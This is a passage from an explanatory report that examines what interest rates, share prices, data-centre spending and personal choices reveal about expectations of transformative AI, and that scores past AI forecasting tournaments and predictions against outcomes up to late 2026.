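In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin calls the interest-rate test a "simple gut check" on the claim that growth of 10 or 30 percent is coming soon, but says it would be hard to infer a forecast of 5 percent growth from interest rates.

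### Whether rates follow growth and danger

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between growth and interest rates with data from up to 89 countries. They used yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere subtracted professional forecasts of inflation from ordinary yields. They also corrected for the risk of government default.

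Real interest rates tended to rise when forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts. On average, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in real rates, whereas logarithmic utility predicts a full point. If the relationship stayed linear, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise real rates by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be easy to detect.

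No country's forecasters have ever expected such a jump, though. Chow and colleagues' main results also exclude cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in interest rates, so other factors normally account for most of it.

Evidence on how people would respond to expecting extinction comes from individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect less time to enjoy the results, but they can't show how far interest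 rates would move if everyone expected to die at the same time.

### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on so many things that their level is weak evidence about AI in particular. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at changes in rates instead. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The paper tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it.

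Yields fell, and at some maturities the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point and lasted for weeks. According to the standard theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth or to think an extreme outcome less likely.

To check whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many maturities, the p-value was 0.039 for a window of 15 days on each side of a release and 0.132 for 30 days. A second test, which shifted the yield series backwards and forwards relative to the release dates, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same windows. By themselves, these results are suggestive but not strong evidence.

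Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later around the same time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier (p = 0.007 for the shorter window) and showed no clear change around the other 13. This difference makes coincidence less likely. The September 2025 version of their paper covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases where the forecast moved earlier, but that estimate is imprecise because there were so few of them.

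The size of the effect is hard to believe. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start with an annual chance at least that high. Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show which of their beliefs changed.

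In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied whether AI news could explain the rise in the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Most estimates have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. Yet in the three-day windows around AI releases, the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

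These falls are much smaller than those Andrews and Farboodi found, perhaps because the windows were shorter. In the study with longer windows, yields began to drop 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers often have a model by then, so the news may leak. But the earlier the drop begins, the harder it is to be sure the release caused it.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it is improving.

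### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection that only a few people might gain from AI. They replied that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the newly rich, who would want to spend early, would have the most influence on them. They also thought that 30 percent growth would be impossible unless the gains were widespread.

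The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which the objection succeeds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his abstract, which reports that growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The one-year formula shows roughly how this could happen. If workers expect their own spending to fall by 2 percent a year, then 1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99, so they would lend even at a real rate of about −1 percent. The owners of AI companies would want to borrow at that rate, and their borrowing would push it up. The dispute is therefore largely about how much the future winners can and will borrow against their expected gains.

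Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result. In its model, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine their share of the gains, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. Rates are therefore a poor guide to when people expect AI to arrive, since they can move either way depending on who people expect to benefit.

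Bond yields also depend on the issuing government's finances. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that AI progress could make US debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. Investors would then accept a lower yield even while expecting more growth. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of insurance against a US default and found no strong pattern around AI model releases, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

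Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection, which is that AI may create new things to buy. If a rich person in 2040 can buy an extra decade of healthy life, a dollar saved for 2040 may be worth more to her than a dollar now. She would then save more because she expects AI to succeed. Even Federal Reserve officials disagree about the direction of the effect on interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the views of the chair, Kevin Warsh, imply a lower one.

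A simpler objection is that few bond traders think about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues answered that anyone who thinks the traders are wrong can borrow at low rates or bet that yields will rise, and that the US Treasury market alone would offer profits of about a trillion dollars. This is a fair challenge to people who claim certainty, but the trade is a bad way to bet on AI. Someone who bet on rising yields at the end of 2022 would have done well, because by August 2026 the inflation-adjusted price of a 30-year bond with a single final payment would have fallen by about a quarter. But TipsWatch attributes most of the 2026 rise in yields to an inflation shock, so she would have profited whether or not she was right about AI. If yields had fallen instead, she might have run out of money long before her forecast about AI came true. And if she expects extinction or unlimited abundance,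 she has little use for the winnings unless other investors adopt her view well beforehand.

### Share prices and data centres

Share prices are even harder to interpret as a measure of beliefs about AI, although they seem a more natural place to look. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at an interest rate that includes a reward for risk. If next year's dividend is $5, dividends grow by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 7 percent, the share is worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02), or $100. Suppose AI raises dividend growth to 5 percent. If the discount rate rises to 10 percent, the share is still worth $100. If it rises to 11 percent, the share falls to $83, even though the company will earn more.

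Chow and colleagues list further problems. Shares would be worthless after extinction, a government might seize a company that built transformative AI, and the company that builds it may not be publicly traded. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around model releases.

Betting on an AI company's profits is also different from betting on the capability of its models. If five companies offer equally capable models, competition may leave none of them with much profit. A company with a mediocre model and loyal customers could do better. A high share price is therefore evidence that investors expect a company to keep some of the value it creates, but only indirect evidence that they expect its models to be powerful.

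Spending on data centres has a similar weakness. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, each dollar invested has to bring in about 26 cents a year after running costs, or $2 trillion a year in total. World output is something like $100 trillion a year, so the investment could pay for itself if AI became an industry earning 2 percent of that, without an explosion in growth. Andrews and Farboodi cite a study by Wachter and Wachter that infers much higher growth expectations from the same kind of spending, though with large uncertainty.

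The break-even credence for one company may be lower still. Suppose a $100 billion data centre would return $300 billion if demand for AI soars and $60 billion if it doesn't. The company should build if it thinks the chance of soaring demand is above one in six. It may build at an even lower credence if it fears that a rival will take its customers.

Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thinks borrowing for data centres is probably already pushing interest rates up. A rise in yields could therefore reflect current construction as well as beliefs about 2040.

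### Pensions, loans and careers

A person's savings can be easier to interpret than a market price, because an observer can ask about her circumstances. Suppose each dollar a 35-year-old puts into her pension will grow to $3, after inflation, by the time she retires, and she values a dollar then half as much as a dollar now. Let p be the probability she assigns to AI making her savings pointless by then, through disaster or abundance. Saving is worthwhile if 3 × 0.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, so p must be below a third. If her employer adds a dollar for each one she puts in, p need only be below two-thirds.

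Someone who takes the employer's money but saves nothing beyond it therefore seems to have a credence between 33 and 67 percent. But if a dollar in retirement is worth only 40 cents now, the same behaviour implies a credence between 17 and 58 percent. Many people have also never made a decision about their pension and stay in the plan their employer picked.

Borrowing choices are also hard to interpret. A person who expects money to lose its importance by 2035 should prefer a 30-year mortgage to a 15-year one, but so should anyone who is short of cash.

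Career choices involve larger stakes. Halperin points out that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they believe another industrial revolution is near, while bond prices don't reflect that belief. Bond investors are also risking something of value, so sincerity doesn't show which group is right. Workers at AI companies are also self-selected, since the people who join are the ones who already expected the most from AI.

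Taking a well-paid job at an AI company is weak evidence that someone believes in transformative AI, because they may have taken it for the pay. A choice that would leave them worse off if AI progress stalled is better evidence. For example, a student who abandons a doctorate because she thinks AI will soon do the research gives up a qualification that she would need if she is wrong. Even this evidence is uncertain, because she may also have left because she was tired of the doctorate.

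### Choices at work

METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly deciding whether experienced developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Some developers chose not to do certain tasks without AI, so the comparison left those tasks out.

Developers can badly distort an experiment's result by withholding the tasks on which AI would save them the most time. Suppose AI saves 60 percent of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 5 percent on the rest, and all the tasks take equally long without it. The average saving is 32.5 percent, but if she withholds every task on which AI saves 60 percent, the experiment will find a saving of 5 percent. METR thinks this kind of selection biased its own estimates downwards.

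The refusals are evidence that developers value AI, but not necessarily that they think it saves much time. Suppose a study pays $200 for a task, and a developer values an hour of her time at $50. If she refuses to do the task without AI, she presumably thinks it would take her more than four hours. But if she finds coding by hand so dull that she would want $80 an hour for it, she would refuse even if she thought the task would take only three hours. In both cases, her choice is about the tools she has now, not the ones she expects in 2030.

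The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, defines a milestone by a choice of this kind. An AI is an "Automated Coder" if it is good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids arguments about whether a system really understands software, and it covers everything the company needs from its programmers, including work that benchmarks leave out.

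No company is likely to face that choice, however. Hiring figures show what a few more or fewer engineers are worth to a company, whereas the milestone depends on what all of them are worth together. Suppose engineers using AI produce 100 units of software a month, engineers without AI would produce 50, and AI alone would produce 20. AI has doubled output, but the company would still rather keep its engineers than the AI. The milestone arrives when AI alone would produce more than the engineers alone. A company might keep hiring after that point if one more engineer still brought in more than her salary, or it might cut staff long before then because sales were falling.

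### Separating beliefs from preferences

All these inferences are difficult because the same choice fits many combinations of belief and preference. Suppose a student turns down a law course that would cost her $200,000 in fees and lost earnings. The degree would add $400,000 to her lifetime income, or nothing if AI makes lawyers redundant. Let p be her credence that it will, and let E be what the work and study are worth to her apart from the money. She refuses if (1 − p) × $400,000 + E is less than $200,000.

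| How she feels about law | E | Credence implied by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | −$100,000 | Above 25% |
| Indifferent | $0 | Above 50% |
| Loves it | +$100,000 | Above 75% |

A second choice can separate the two. Suppose a foundation offers to pay the extra income itself if AI makes lawyers redundant. With this guarantee, her credence no longer matters, and the smallest extra income for which she would take the course is G₁ = $200,000 − E. Without the guarantee, the smallest is G₂ = ($200,000 − E)/(1 − p). Dividing one by the other removes E:

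p = 1 − G₁/G₂.

If she would accept $150,000 with the guarantee and $250,000 without it, her credence is 0.4, and she values the work itself at $50,000.

The calculation assumes that she is risk-neutral and that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not AI replaces lawyers. If a dollar would be worth half as much to her in a world where it does, the same two answers imply a credence of 0.57. An observer can't find out which figure is right by offering her more sums of money that depend on whether AI replaces lawyers, because a higher credence and a less valuable dollar offset each other in every such choice. The observer would need a non-monetary reward that she would value equally in both cases.

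Comparing bonds of different lengths also helps separate impatience from expected growth. Impatience raises all yields by about the same amount, while a belief that growth will jump in five years raises yields only on bonds that last longer than five years. In the earlier example, a 20 percent credence puts the ten-year yield about 1.6 points above the five-year yield, whether impatience is zero or 1 percent. Lenders also want extra interest for tying up their money for longer, so an observer would have to subtract that extra interest first.

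The drawback of asking about more choices is that the questions will usually be hypothetical, since few foundations will insure a student against AI. Her answer is then a stated belief again, with nothing at stake, unless the organiser picks one of her choices at random and carries it out, as in the matching method.

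## How accurate past forecasts of AI have been

By late 2026, enough questions had been settled to check several large sets of AI forecasts against what happened. Panels of forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress, especially on mathematics and revenue, while many of the most widely quoted optimists overestimated it.

### Judging a record

A score means little without a *baseline*, a simple rule that anyone could have followed. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09 on a set of questions about whether events will happen, and one event in ten happened. Someone who answered 10 percent every time would also have scored 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9), so the forecaster has shown no skill. Common baselines are to predict no change, to extend the present trend, or to use the public's predictions.

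An event that happens refutes a forecast only if the forecast gave it zero probability. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 percent chance, one in five of them will happen. Each outcome is still evidence about which forecaster to trust. If one forecaster gave an event 20 percent and a rival gave it 50 percent, the rival gave it 2.5 times as much probability. If the event happens, an observer who had trusted the two equally should now put 71 percent of that trust in the rival.

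Calibration takes many questions to test. If a calibrated forecaster gives 20 percent to each of 50 independent events, about 10 should happen, but anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because one new training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same month. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions reveal about as much about calibration as

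n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 questions are worth about three.

Ten forecasts may all miss for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15 percent chance that AI progress will speed up sharply. If it does, she thinks each of ten benchmark scores has a 90 percent chance of passing some threshold, and if it doesn't, just under 8 percent. Her overall forecast for each benchmark is then 20 percent, and her views imply a 14 percent chance that eight or more will pass. If the benchmarks were independent, that chance would be only about 1 in 13,000, so anyone who treated them as independent and saw eight pass would wrongly conclude that she was badly calibrated.

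### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

Early predictions about AI were mostly informal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and Sotala, who reviewed 95 of them and could not tell the experts' predictions apart from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran some of the first systematic AI forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023. In August 2021, the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was about 7 percent. Steinhardt's paid forecasters gave a median of about 13 percent for June 2022 and 52 percent for 2025. A Google model scored 50 percent in June 2022, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025. Progress on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, also beat their median forecast, but progress on making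 image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering fell short.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. According to a notice from the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions between June and October 2022, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

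| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But three of the four tests reward multi-step reasoning, and language models improved at all of them together. If the four outcomes count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1, the typical ratio for a single outcome.

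Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters probably offset some of their poor results on AI with better ones on climate technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both subjects. Forecasters who expect little change will tend to do better on slow-moving fields than on fast-moving ones, so their overall scores depend partly on the mix of questions.

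The typical participant easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending current trends. The institute attributes this to the fact that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, but it did not beat the rule that extended current trends.

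The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, and noise in the accuracy scores also pulls it towards zero. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as 0.15. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists, but it is too imprecise to prove that short-run skill is irrelevant.

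More data of this kind may not settle the matter, because good calibration on next year's benchmarks may not carry over to distant questions, as Sarma and colleagues warn. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of AGI, since no question about it has resolved. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

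### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey, which lost its question on persuasion when OpenAI stopped rating that risk, drew 421 forecasters. They were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly.

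Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate on benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
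| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks that use percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points. Assuming no change would have produced an average error of 40 points, or 30 for someone who waited until OpenAI announced its o3 model, shortly after the survey opened. But that baseline is not hard to beat when AI is improving so quickly. Extending the trend in past scores would be a tougher baseline, but FrontierMath was only weeks old and didn't have a trend yet.

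The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median of forecasts made before o3 was about 30 percent below the eventual score, the median of those made afterwards was about 10 percent above it, and the combined median fell in between. Respondents were far off on Cybench partly because they were also forecasting what companies would disclose, and many thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

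The last column shows that, on average, 81 percent of respondents' 80 percent intervals contained the benchmark result. That is close to the 80 percent expected of well-calibrated forecasters, and much better than Carlini's readers did with their narrow ranges. But the average is based on only five benchmark results, because everyone who forecast a given benchmark faced the same outcome. For example, all 149 people who gave a valid interval for RE-Bench were forecasting the same score. If AI progress had been slightly different that year, the score could have fallen outside most of their intervals.

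The forecasters did worse on questions about outcomes other than benchmark scores. Only 58 percent of their intervals contained the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected the three companies to be earning $16 billion a year by December 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which from the right starting point would have given about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure accounts for roughly 40 percent of the shortfall, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected.

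The forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. For OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models, their median forecasts gave a 60 percent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. This result shows no sign of skill, but three related questions are far too few to rule out skill.

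Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who gave later dates, with the later group very slightly ahead (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that good benchmark forecasts from a group with a median date of 2030 would naively suggest that the world is on track for that date. The inference is naive because respondents with quite different dates forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Their disagreement is about what high scores will lead to.

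Some members of the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, ranked high among the 413 forecasters. Jonas Vollmer came 10th and Thomas Larsen 16th. Their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and resolved the questions, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, said she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The usual complaint is that people make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

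### Early results for 2026

A second AI Digest survey closed in January 2026, and its questions settle at the end of the year. Cotra published her own forecasts that month, and several can already be checked. She was about 80 percent sure that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which it did. She was about as sure that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That forecast looks wrong given the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. She had made five forecasts of that kind and expected about one to be wrong.

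Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizons shows the danger of judging a forecast early. Her median forecast for the longest horizon at 50 percent success was 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and about 40 hours. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, which is close to her original median and well inside her range.

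LEAP's panellists forecast the same measure at 80 percent success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80 percent. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

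In eighteen days, the horizon had passed the public's median and covered most of the progress that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year. It is harder to say how far the medians will fall short by December. METR's chart had no newer measurement in August, and the 27-hour figure in November is for 50 percent success. In April the leading figures were about 12 hours at 50 percent and 1.5 hours at 80 percent, a ratio of eight. If that ratio still held, 27 hours at 50 percent would mean 3.4 hours at 80 percent, the same as the experts' median. But Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and extending the May figure at that rate gives about 14 hours by the end of the year. The two estimates differ fourfold, partly because METR changed its tasks in between.

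Even a direct measurement would leave some doubt about a gap of a few hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. Forecasts of how quickly horizons grow are therefore easier to score than forecasts of their length in hours.

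LEAP's programming forecasts fell behind even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 hard problems at the time, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three, though none had solved more than one.

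### The Millennium Prize forecasts

LEAP's experts gave AI about a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030. AI produced a proof of one problem within about a year of the survey, but that doesn't show that these forecasts were wrong, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. A panellist could have thought AI had a 40 percent chance of producing a proof early enough and still answered 20 percent, if she gave even odds that the institute would act in time.

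In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, panel member Dan Mayland explained why he put the chance at 2 percent by 2027, 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. The two-year rule all but excluded 2027. His 2030 estimate was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. The proof came at about the time Hassabis had suggested, but from another company. If the question settles as yes by 2030, Mayland will have given that outcome twice the probability that the median panellist did.

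AI researchers had expected a much longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. We can't tell from the median alone what chance they gave 2026, but if they thought a solution equally likely each year until it came, it would imply about 4 percent by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on the LEAP panel, had given a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

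### Did almost everyone expect too little?

Todd compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
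|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* scenario: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: small | Small |

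*AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of a very fast takeoff, and many readers thought it wild when it appeared in April 2025. Todd cites the project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, which would make it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario describes what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast.

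Todd says his own forecasts predicted progress that was too slow because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many others probably did something similar. If so, most of the four misses in the table share a cause, and together they are much weaker evidence than four separate failures would be.

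Checking forecasts before their deadlines also biases the comparison, because underestimates can be identified sooner than overestimates. A revenue forecast of $90 billion for December can prove too low in July, but Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies cannot prove too high until December is over. Todd acknowledges that it may. This objection does not apply to FrontierMath, since no result in the last months of the year could make the forecast of 32 percent correct.

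His verdict on company leaders is the least well supported, because they seldom gave numbers or terms that anyone could score. He suggests that readers would have done well to expect anything the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months instead. That may be good advice, but he chose this adjustment after seeing the results, and it allows a promise to come true up to a year late.

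Taylor, who collects public predictions, found instead that most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, which Taylor judged false in any relevant sense. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was a year too early. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), one of the five predictions settled by September had come true. The oldest failure is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

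Five hand-picked predictions cannot support a percentage, and Taylor warns that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to be those who expect the most. This selection can produce a list of failed forecasts even when forecasters as a group are unbiased. Suppose 100 people forecast the date of a milestone, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 12 months. The ten most optimistic forecasts, which are the ones newspapers quote, will be about 21 months too early on average.

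Todd's evidence and Taylor's are therefore compatible. Since 2021, the median panel member has underestimated progress on most measures of what models can do, while the boldest individuals have predicted faster progress than occurred. A reader who has heard only the boldest forecasts may wrongly conclude that AI has generally fallen short of expectations.

### When scores run ahead of usefulness

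Most forecasts that proved too low were about tests whose answers a computer can check. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that its time horizons describe what a newcomer without background knowledge could do in a given time. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

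Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. The tasks come from one small research organisation, but its staff know what a good result looks like, which is rarely true of people who write benchmarks for other professions.

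The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the most ambitious version of this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates horizons at 80 percent success from benchmark scores and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, his benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, his estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That would put the companies' horizons on real work at about 12 and 9 minutes.

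His benchmark estimate is probably much too high. It puts the 80 percent horizon in September about equal to the 50 percent horizon that METR reported in November, but a model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May is more accurate, the gap with OpenAI's figure is about 15-fold instead of 133-fold.

Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15 percent are, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. Raising the success rate from 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) to 94 percent (16 to 1) then requires tasks a quarter as long, so the impossible tasks would cut the measured horizon to a quarter. That would leave a roughly fourfold gap, still large enough to matter to anyone who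 uses METR's chart to predict when AI will replace researchers.

Customers were paying for AI at nearly twice the rate that even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey had expected. This is some evidence against the view that models are impressive but not useful, though customers may be buying in hope or because their competitors are. Outside mathematics, forecasters have underestimated spending on AI by more, and more often, than anything else. Forecasters who expected little change in GDP and employment by 2026 have been right, so a good record on benchmark questions is weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about jobs.

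### Markets against panels

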